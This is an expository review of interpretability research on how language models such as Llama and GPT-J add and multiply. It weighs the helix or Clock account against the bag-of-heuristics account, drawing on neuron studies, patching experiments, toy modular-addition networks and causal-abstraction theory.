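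Multiplication requires a much more precise estimate than addition does. A model that mistakes 36 for 37 in 36 + 59 gets an estimate that is off by 1, but one that mistakes 37 for 38 in 37 × 24 is off by 24. An estimate within 5% of the right answer, 888, could lie anywhere from 844 to 932. Nine numbers in that range end in 8, so the last digit and the rough size aren't enough to determine the tens digit.

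More rules could identify the answer. Because 24 is divisible by 3 and by 4, the product is too, and 888 is the only one of the nine candidates that meets both conditions. Such rules suit multiplication especially well, since a product is divisible by 3 whenever either factor is, while for a sum the model needs the remainders of both operands. With 37 × 23, where neither factor is divisible by 3 or 4, the model would again have to combine two remainders.

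The helix's circles help less with multiplication. The circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 determine only the last digit. The circle of period 100 would identify the last two digits, 88, but to find the right position on it, the model needs both digits of both factors and must do nearly the whole multiplication. A bag of heuristics can use a remainder after division by 3, which none of the helix's circles represents.

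### Neurons for each operation

Nikankin and colleagues found remainder rules of this kind. One multiplication neuron in layer 30 of Llama 3-8B has three labels: first operand divisible by 13, second operand divisible by 13, and result divisible by 13. The ten numbers that its value vector promotes most, including 585, 936 and 364, are all multiples of 13. Nikankin and colleagues chose their four published examples for each operation at random from the important neurons, so neurons like this one may not be very rare. This neuron is among the clearest evidence for a rule that the helix's periods cannot express.

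Llama 3-8B gets 84% of multiplication problems and 92% of division problems right. GPT-J gets 46% and 64% right, much better than its 23% on addition, but the tasks are not equally hard. Answers must be a single token, which limits products to 1,000 in Llama and about 520 in GPT-J, so at least one factor has to be fairly small. Division answers include only the whole-number part of the result, so half of them are 0.

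The circuit also explains multiplication least well, with a faithfulness of 0.90 despite the extra attention heads, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for the other operations. The knockouts by rule were also less selective in multiplication and division. The bag of heuristics covers more operations than the Clock does, but the evidence for it is strongest in addition and subtraction, which rotation could also handle.

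The researchers state that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it, which overstates the separation. The figure appears to come from the average overlap between pairs of operations, which is 54% of the two circuits' combined neurons. Since all the circuits are the same size, this means that each circuit shares about 70% of its neurons with the other. If all pairs overlap to a similar degree, at most about 30% of an operation's neurons can be unique to it. The model evidently uses many of the same neurons for different operations, perhaps because rules such as "the result is between 150 and 180" are useful in all of them.

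Subtraction is a good test of how much the operations have in common, because on a circle it is addition with the second angle reversed. A model could reverse the angle by changing the sign of its sine, then use the same neurons as for addition. Baeumel and colleagues found little sign of this in Llama 3-8B. They compared the 100 neurons per layer that best distinguished different calculations at each digit position. The addition and subtraction sets overlapped by 19% for the units, 9% for the tens and 20% for the hundreds.

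The overlap is much lower than in the earlier comparison, but Nikankin and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on the answer, not by how well they indicate the digits. A neuron can affect both operations but be a good indicator of the digits in only one. Even if the operations used separate neurons, the model could still be using rotation, with one set of neurons for each direction.

### The helix on other tasks

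Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix for an operand outside addition. They repeated their patching experiment on five other tasks, with these average increases in the logit of the original answer:

| Task | Real activation | First nine principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
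| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of $a$ after division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The helix reproduces 95% of the real activation's effect in subtraction, compared with 86% in addition. In multiplication by 1.5 it reproduces only 66%, less than the principal components do and barely more than the polynomial. In division, the helix and the polynomial do equally well. The waves that matter so much for addition and subtraction therefore add little to a smooth curve in multiplication by 1.5 and division.

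GPT-J gets 80% of the multiplications and 98% of the divisions right, so it must use information about $a$ that the helix lacks. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the representation of numbers probably has additional structure. Some of this structure may have nothing to do with multiplying, since the helix also does slightly worse than the principal components when GPT-J solves $x - a = 0$, where it only has to repeat $a$.

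These tasks are also a weak test of multiplication. The second number is always 1.5, so the model never has to combine two varying factors, and it could add half of $a$ to $a$ rather than multiply. The results show which features of an operand the model uses, but they don't show how it computes a product.

### Partial products in pretrained models

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, studied multiplication with two varying factors in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B. They used two-digit problems that the models answered correctly and whose answer is a single token. At the "=" position, they looked for quantities from written multiplication, such as carries and partial products (the products of single pairs of digits, such as 7 × 4 = 28 in 37 × 24).

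Linear probes could detect nearly every quantity. This is weak evidence that the models compute these quantities, because they all depend on the operands' digits and a probe for one can succeed by reading another. The team therefore also fitted geometric shapes to the activations. Whenever one shape clearly fit best, it was either a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes with the number) or a torus (a combination of two circles).

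Next, they removed the directions that encode related quantities and tested whether the evidence for the shape grew stronger. If it did not, they classed the shape as inherited from those quantities. The shape for the last digit of the product was inherited in all 30 cases they could judge. In 37 × 24, the final 8 comes from 7 × 4 = 28, so the model might seem to compute 28 first and then take its last digit.

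Kumar and colleagues say they expected this result for a mathematical reason. All products that end in 8 come from a few partial products, such as 28 and 48, so the average activation for a final 8 is a weighted average of the activations for those partial products. Any model whose activations reveal the last digit would tend to give the same result, even if it never computes 28.

The interventions are more informative. The team replaced the activations along a shape's directions, at most five, with their average. Averaged over the quantities and layers, accuracy fell by these numbers of percentage points:

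| Model | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 15.0 | 7.6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.7 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2.0 | 2.2 |

Curved number representations therefore matter for multiplication too, and in Pythia they matter more than for addition. A model can store digits on circles and combine them in some other way, so this does not show that models multiply with the Clock algorithm. Kumar and colleagues did not examine individual neurons, and they name both Fourier features and heuristic neurons as possible sources of the curved shapes.

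### Carries and split numbers

A model that writes a sum as one token does not need a separate carrying step. On the circle of period 100, the angles for 36 and 47 include their units digits, so adding them gives the angle for 83. A model that handles each digit position separately, as Baeumel and colleagues propose for Llama 3-8B, needs some way to determine the carry into each position.

The neurons for the units do not seem to supply the carry, since copying their activations from a sum with a carry mostly changed only the units. For example, with activations from 347 + 415 = 762, the answer to 347 + 231 should shift from 578 to 572, not to 582. The carry from the tens likewise mostly failed to reach the hundreds. The carry could come from a rough estimate of the whole sum, as in Haiku, but the experiment does not show its source.

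Llama 3-70B and OLMo 2 7B also have groups for single digits, for both addition and subtraction. Replacing one group's activations gave exactly the intended answer in 44% to 64% of cases in OLMo, but in only 8% to 34% in Llama 3-70B. Either the groups describe the larger model less well, or the method for finding them works less well there.

All of these models read and write a three-digit number as one token. Gemma 2 9B instead splits 347 into 3, 4 and 7, so it has to write the 5 of an answer such as 578 first. Baeumel and colleagues examined the model when it was about to write this first digit, and found that 70% to 90% of the MLP neurons in the later layers belonged to the hundreds group. They found a large tens group only in layers 28 to 31, and no units group. They suggest that the model computes the digit it is about to write and uses the next position to check for a carry.

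Looking one position ahead is not always enough. In 347 + 253, the hundreds digits add up to 5 and the tens digits to 9, so the first digit of the answer depends on whether the units produce a carry. Here 7 + 3 does, and the carry passes through the tens to make the sum 600. A model that ignored the units when producing the first digit could not reliably choose between 5 and 6. Kantamneni and Tegmark agree that Gemma must need further algorithms to combine its digit tokens, so neither main account is complete for models like Gemma.

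A similar problem arises in Llama for numbers above 999, which are split into blocks of up to three digits. Small networks trained to add such numbers also developed periodic features, but rotation within a block does not provide the carry from the block to its right.

A number's representation can depend on how many digits it has, even when it is a single token. GPT-J's number line is discontinuous at 100, so Kantamneni and Tegmark's results for operands from 0 to 99 may not apply to 347 + 231.

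### Multiplying four-digit numbers

Carrying becomes harder in long multiplication, because each column adds up several products. If $a_0$ and $b_0$ are the last digits of the factors, $a_1$ and $b_1$ the digits before them and so on, column $k$ of the answer follows from

$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \lfloor \hat{c}_k/10 \rfloor$$

Here $c_k$ is the digit to write, $r_k$ is the carry to the next column, and $\hat{c}_k$ is a running sum that determines both. For 37 × 24, the columns are:

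| Column | Products of digits | Running sum with carry | Digit | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 4 = 28 | 28 | 8 | 2 |
| Tens | 7 × 2 + 3 × 4 = 26 | 28 | 8 | 2 |
| Hundreds | 3 × 2 = 6 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

With four-digit factors, the middle columns combine up to four products and depend on every column to their right. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers on this task from scratch. The models read and wrote numbers from the last digit to the first, so they could work out each carry before they needed it. A two-layer model with ordinary training on questions and answers got 81% of single digits right but less than 1% of whole answers. It learned the first digits and the last one but never the middle ones. A 12-layer model did no better.

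The researchers then trained a two-layer model with a method called implicit chain of thought. At first, the training examples included the written steps of the calculation. The researchers removed a few more tokens of these steps in each round, until only the question and the answer were left. The finished model got 100% of the test problems right without writing any steps.

To see how, the team examined the attention heads. In the first layer, each head attends to one digit from each factor and stores information about that pair at a position in the text. When the model produces the third digit from the right, heads in the second layer attend to the positions that hold the three pairs for that column and the pairs that determine the carry.

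Bai and colleagues describe this as storing and retrieving partial products. Strictly, what a head stores is a weighted sum of two vectors, one for each digit:

$$\alpha A_i + (1-\alpha) B_j$$

Such a vector identifies the pair of digits but not yet their product. For example, 3 × 4 and 2 × 6 generally give different vectors although both equal 12, so a later step must compute the product. The study traces which digits the model combines and where, but not how it multiplies them.

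The evidence that the model combines the right information is stronger. A linear probe could read the running sum $\hat{c}_k$ from the successful model much more accurately than from the one that failed. The researchers then trained a new two-layer model without any written steps, but with an extra objective that required two of its heads to predict the running sum. It got 99% of answers right. The architecture can therefore do long multiplication, but the solution is hard to find through ordinary training.

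The successful model also represents digits with Fourier features. In its final layer, the ten digits form the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits at one end and the odd digits at the other. A digit's position around its pentagon gives its remainder after division by 5. A constant and waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 account for 84% to 99% of the variation in the embeddings, the last MLP's output weights and the final layer. The match is good but less striking than it looks, because with only ten digits these waves would account for about 56% of the variation in a random pattern.

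This model could still use rotation to add. The digit in a column is a sum of products modulo 10, and the Clock algorithm is well suited to such sums once another mechanism has computed the products. The prism would be a suitable place to read the result, but Bai and colleagues did not test whether the model adds this way.

Part of the difficulty may also come from writing numbers in a single line. According to *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026), long multiplication needs only neighbouring values when the products of digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, and a network with 321 parameters can do it. That network is given the grid, but a language model has to bring the digits together itself.

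Large models have had trouble with long products too. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) tested Gemini, Qwen, OpenAI and xAI models and measured difficulty as the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits. This is 16 for 37 × 24 and 100 for two five-digit numbers without zeros. Accuracy often fell close to zero above 100. The paper also compared how likely two Qwen models were to write the opening of each of three methods. Both favoured splitting one factor by place value over column multiplication and rounding. This comparison measures which explanation a model is likely to write, which may not match its internal calculation, as Haiku's description of addition shows.

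*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) describes a more direct test for models that write out long multiplication. For 37 × 24, the written steps are 148 and 740. A researcher changes 148 to 158 and lets the model continue. If it writes 898, it relies on the written steps. If it still writes 888, the researcher counts the answer as recalled from memory, although the model might instead have computed it in a single pass.

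## Whether many narrow rules can amount to an algorithm

Bai and colleagues' best small transformer got every test multiplication right, so it seems natural to say it had learned an algorithm. Llama and GPT-J make mistakes on much shorter problems, and researchers disagree about whether they use algorithms. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models do arithmetic with "neither robust algorithms nor memorization", whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark say GPT-J uses the Clock algorithm. Since the same neuron can fit both descriptions, part of this disagreement may be about what counts as an algorithm rather than how the models work.

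### What column addition has

Nikankin and colleagues give the vertical addition that children learn as an example of a robust algorithm. It produces intermediate sums that later steps use, takes its steps in a fixed order, works for every pair of whole numbers and gives the exact answer. A method can have some of these properties without the others, so it helps to check them one at a time:

| Possible requirement | Clock account | Bag-of-heuristics account |
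|---|---|---|
| An intermediate sum that later steps use | Yes, the helix for $a+b$ | Not needed, since each rule can support answers directly |
| A fixed order of steps | Yes, though the circles can vote in any order | Only where one rule prepares features for another |
| Validity for all inputs of a kind | Yes, for every pair within the model's range | Only if the rules cover every pair |
| Exactness | Yes, if the model rotates precisely enough | Yes, if the right answer always gets the most support |

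The accounts disagree about whether the model computes an intermediate sum. In the Clock account, GPT-J's middle layers write the sum and its later layers read it. In a bag of independent rules, a neuron for results between 150 and 180 and a neuron for results ending in 8 could each work from the operands, and no part of the model would need to hold the sum, 158. The experiments that copied a sum from a question about months into an addition prompt favour an intermediate sum, at least in Llama 3.1-8B. The neurons' labels could still be accurate, because neurons in later layers might apply their rules to a sum that earlier layers had already computed. The rules would then depend on the same sum and so would not be independent.

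The two accounts differ mostly in how much they emphasize the order of steps. Some order is needed in a bag of heuristics, because indirect heuristics have to come before the neurons that use them, and the Clock ends by adding scores from several circles, which it could do in any order.

Column addition works for numbers of any length. Neither team showed that a language model's method does, because both used only numbers that fit in one token. Within that range, rotation treats every pair of numbers alike, while a bag of heuristics might have strong rules for some pairs and weak ones for others. Whether a language model treats all pairs alike is also a question of fact, but it is hard to test because the training text may have included any given short sum.

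Whether the models' methods count as algorithms depends most on how exact an algorithm must be. If an algorithm must always produce the right answer, Llama and GPT-J do not have one for addition, whichever account is correct. If it only has to produce the right answer when carried out perfectly, rotation qualifies, and so would any bag of heuristics in which the correct number always gets the most votes, as 83 did under the four rules in the earlier example.

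### What mistakes reveal about the method

A defender of the bag-of-heuristics account can reply that the model's mistakes count against a general procedure. Such a procedure should work equally well however the question is written, but Llama 3-8B multiplies much better in Python code than in word problems. Many heuristic neurons also fire for only some of the problems their labels cover. This patchiness is easy to explain if training built up the rules separately, but has no obvious cause if the model uses one method for all arithmetic.

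A defender of the Clock can answer that people who know column addition also make mistakes, so errors in carrying out a procedure do not show that there is no procedure. Nikankin and colleagues' failure analysis fits this reply fairly well, because the relevant rules were present on the failed problems and only gave the right answer slightly less support.

In small networks, noise can largely hide a procedure. Swaroop's networks that were trained on some wrong answers had most of the structure they needed, but they almost always failed on unseen sums until he replaced their weights with ideal waves. If these networks had an algorithm before the replacement, then having an algorithm doesn't require giving exact answers in practice.

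The reply can also be tested on GPT-J. If noise around the waves caused the model's errors, replacing the neurons' real pre-activations with the fitted waves should have improved its performance. When Kantamneni and Tegmark did this, performance fell. The fitted formula must therefore miss something useful, though that could be more waves as easily as unrelated rules. Noise may still explain some of GPT-J's errors, but this experiment doesn't directly support that.

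### The Clock and the Pizza

Small networks that add modulo a fixed number are better test cases, because researchers can check them on every possible input and examine every weight. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, and others had attention fixed to give every token the same weight. Both kinds could learn to place numbers on circles, but those with fixed attention used the midpoint between the two operands' positions instead of adding their angles.

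A 12-hour clock face shows why this works. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2 o'clock. The midpoint between 12 and 4 lies in the same direction but nearer the centre, and the midpoint between 10 and 6 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8 o'clock. Each pair adds up to 4 on the clock, and all three midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Every sum has its own line, and the regions around these lines look like pizza slices. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the answer, since 2 and 8 o'clock both become 4.

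For one circle, the two algorithms give a candidate answer $c$ these scores:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the Pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 1 when the operands are equal and 0 when they are opposite each other. The pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) have different sums, but both have their midpoint at the centre, so a single circle is not enough to distinguish them.

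The Pizza algorithm suits a plain MLP because it does not need to multiply one operand's coordinates by the other's. To double an angle $t$, a network can use

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$$

which is never off by more than 0.17. Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute an absolute value.

Zhong and colleagues tested the formulas on a network with fixed attention by keeping one circle of its embeddings at a time. On each of the three main circles, the Pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variation in the logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle, 91.4% with three, and 100% with six. The other three circles are partners of the main ones, with every angle doubled. Two numbers that are opposite each other on a main circle are close together on its partner, so the partner works best where the main circle fails.

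Each circle is thus a partial method that fails on a predictable set of pairs, and the network becomes exact by adding up the circles' outputs. This is close to what a bag of heuristics does, yet the researchers call it an algorithm. Combining several imperfect methods therefore doesn't by itself rule out that a model is using an algorithm.

The team also trained networks with a mixture of fixed and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, though some seemed to combine the two. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for future study.

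### One neuron as one rectangle

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how the neurons of a Pizza network double the angle. Each neuron reads a wave shifted by some angle $\phi$ and writes a wave shifted by $2\phi$. If there were a neuron for every possible $\phi$, their combined output would be an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \frac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

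The right-hand side is the Clock's score times a constant, and the midpoint's distance from the centre multiplies the whole expression. The network has only 512 neurons, divided among four frequencies, so it approximates the area under the curve with rectangles, one per neuron. For the four frequencies, the approximation was off by 3% to 5% on average.

The researchers then trained 151 networks from different random starting points. In 100 of them, every neuron read and wrote waves of the same main frequency. The errors were below 10% for 82% of the circles in these 100 networks. The explanation therefore covers most of the trained networks.

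In the network they studied most closely, the complete logits fit the Clock formula ($R^2$ of 0.98) better than the Pizza formula (0.86). The neurons also respond to a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which supports the right answer when the operands are nearly opposite and so makes up for most of the Pizza's weakness. So even when researchers can inspect the whole network, its classification depends on whether they look at the logits or at how the network computes them.

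Like a heuristic neuron, a neuron in this network fires for many pairs of operands, raises the scores of many answers and cannot determine the sum alone. Together the neurons form an algorithm because the shift in each neuron's output is twice the shift in its input, and the shifts cover the circle fairly evenly. Researchers could look for similar regularities among the labelled neurons in Llama. If the neurons with last-digit rules peak at all ten digits and have matching outputs, they are more than a collection of unrelated rules.

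*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that, for addition modulo an odd prime, the neurons need even less coordination with one another. Each neuron applies a ReLU to the sum of a wave in $a$ with a random shift $\phi_1$ and a wave in $b$ with an independent random shift $\phi_2$, then writes a wave in $c$ with the shift $\phi_1+\phi_2$. As the number of neurons grows, the probability that the network answers correctly tends to 1.

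The reason is that the neurons' individual peculiarities average out. Over all possible shifts, one neuron's mean contribution to the score of $c$ is

$$\frac{4}{3\pi^2}\cos(w(a+b-c)) \approx 0.135\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

which is the Clock's score again, times a constant. No neuron holds the sum, the order of the neurons does not matter, and nothing coordinates their shifts. Each neuron only has to promote the answers that match what it reads, as a direct heuristic does. This is the clearest proof that many narrow rules can amount to an exact procedure. It does not show that Llama's rules do, since they come in many types and training did not choose them at random.

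If every neuron uses the same shift for both operands, the average becomes the Pizza's score instead. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recorded which pair of operands most activated each neuron in hundreds of trained networks. In transformers with either fixed or ordinary attention, the two operands in that pair were usually close to each other, which indicates that the shifts are usually close to equal. They concluded that the supposed Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm, contrary to Zhong and colleagues.

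### A template that covers both

McCracken and colleagues go further and argue that all these networks follow one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. With the exact theorem, you can find a number modulo 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be in both the list 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the list 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 in both lists is 10.

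A network cannot split addition modulo 59 this way, because 59 is prime. According to McCracken and colleagues, it uses approximate cosets, the groups of neighbours on a circle described earlier, instead of exact remainders. For each of a few frequencies, some neurons fire for a group that includes the answer. The network adds up their outputs, and the number common to all the groups gets the highest total.

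Their evidence comes from many networks with one to four layers, including MLPs and the transformers of Zhong and colleagues. In the MLPs, the researchers could replace every neuron with fitted waves in each operand separately and keep 100% accuracy. In the transformers, this worked in the first layer, but later layers also needed waves in $a+b$. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as predicted by their theorem about the correct answer's lead over other answers. Networks that added modulo 66 tended to learn frequencies that share a factor with 66, which make exact remainders possible.

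This is good evidence that the networks have a lot in common. Whether they use the same algorithm depends on how much detail the definition of "algorithm" should include. McCracken and colleagues compare their template to a search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures. At that level, the Clock and the Pizza count as one algorithm, but they count as two if the definition includes how a network combines the operands.

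The template also fits the bag of heuristics well. A rule about remainders picks out an exact coset. A range rule, such as one for 150 to 180, picks out an approximate coset, because on a circle that the numbers go around only once, an approximate coset is a run of neighbouring numbers. By this standard, a bag of remainder and range rules that reliably singles out the answer would be an algorithm. However, the template is too broad to show whether the model computes a sum before applying its rules, which is one of the factual questions on which the two accounts differ.

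### An ordered procedure with a bag inside

The small transformer of Exoo and colleagues shows that an ordered procedure can have an unordered step. Its input assigns numbers to letters, such as $c=1$ and $b=17$, and then gives a sum to compute, such as $b+19$ modulo 59. Attention first looks up each letter's number. One MLP then adds the numbers, and it receives nearly the same vector whether the operands are written as numbers or letters.

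The order matters here because attention must find the numbers before the MLP can add them. Within the MLP, though, the neurons take waves as input and add their outputs together in no particular order. Someone describing the whole network would call it an algorithm, but might describe the single neurons in the MLP as something much like a bag of rules.

The researchers also tested whether the method worked for all inputs. They removed about 30% of the possible pairs of numbers, in every form, from the training data, and the network still got 99.4% of these sums right. It needed to see at least a quarter of all pairs to generalise this well. This result rules out a table of answers but not a bag of heuristics, since narrow rules can also cover pairs missing from training.

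### Whether only one explanation fits

The evidence for both accounts comes largely from interventions such as patching and ablation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether such evidence can single out one explanation. They used networks small enough to test every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR from simpler operations in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately whether each input is the only 1.

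The researchers searched in two ways:

- They looked for circuits that reproduce the network's answers on their own, then tried to interpret the neurons in them. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each.
- They started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that respond to interventions exactly as the algorithm's variables do. They found 159 perfect matches, and both algorithms had some.

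Nikankin and colleagues worked in roughly the first way, finding important neurons and then labelling them. Kantamneni and Tegmark were closer to the second, fitting a helix and then testing it by patching. The circuit is highly faithful and the patching tests succeeded, but neither result rules out other interpretations of the same neurons or activations.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that the circuits researchers identify vary with reasonable choices in the analysis, and that these circuits are not functionally interchangeable. Since the two teams used different prompts, operands and ways of ranking neurons, some of the difference between their accounts could come from their methods.

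Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way. Rules and waves simplify the network differently, so both could be useful descriptions of one neuron. But the claims that Llama does and does not compute an intermediate sum are incompatible regardless. A researcher who only wants to predict or change a model's answers may not need a unique explanation, but these claims still need separate tests.

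How serious the problem is in language models is unclear. The median number of interpretations found by the first search rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. But networks that learned several logical operations at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four operations. Language models are much larger and also learn far more tasks, so the toy results do not show which effect is stronger in them.

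### What happens when any mapping is allowed

The second way of searching comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a common language for mechanistic interpretability. It matches an algorithm's variables with parts of a network's activations. If changing a variable in the algorithm and changing its counterpart in the network always have the same effect, the algorithm is a valid abstract description of the network. Distributed alignment search, which Feucht and colleagues used on Llama, looks for such a match along a few directions in activation space.

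Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is uninformative if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated, because any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves it. The proof mainly assumes that different inputs never produce identical activations and that, at every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible answer. On the sums that GPT-J gets right, a complicated enough matching could therefore make the model appear to use rotation, a bag of rules or column addition.

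Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. The task was to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier. With a flexible mapping, the researchers perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. When they restricted the mapping to linear directions, only the fully trained model came close to a perfect match.

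The restrictions in the arithmetic studies therefore matter. Feucht and colleagues allowed only a few linear directions, so their match between Llama's activations and an intermediate sum is much harder to dismiss. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix also has a fixed, simple form, and it failed when they shuffled the numbers. Nikankin and colleagues tied their labels to single neurons, which left even less freedom in choosing where to look, but their long list of candidate rules gave them freedom in choosing the labels.

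The idea that models store information in linear directions is still an assumption, and Sutter and colleagues could not give a formal reason to prefer such directions. They suggest testing whether a mapping also works on new inputs, and their own flexible mapping did badly on names that were not in its training data. The helix passed a modest test of this kind, since it beat the principal components on numbers left out of the fit. The evidence from Llama is stronger, because activations copied from questions about months produced the right sums in addition prompts.
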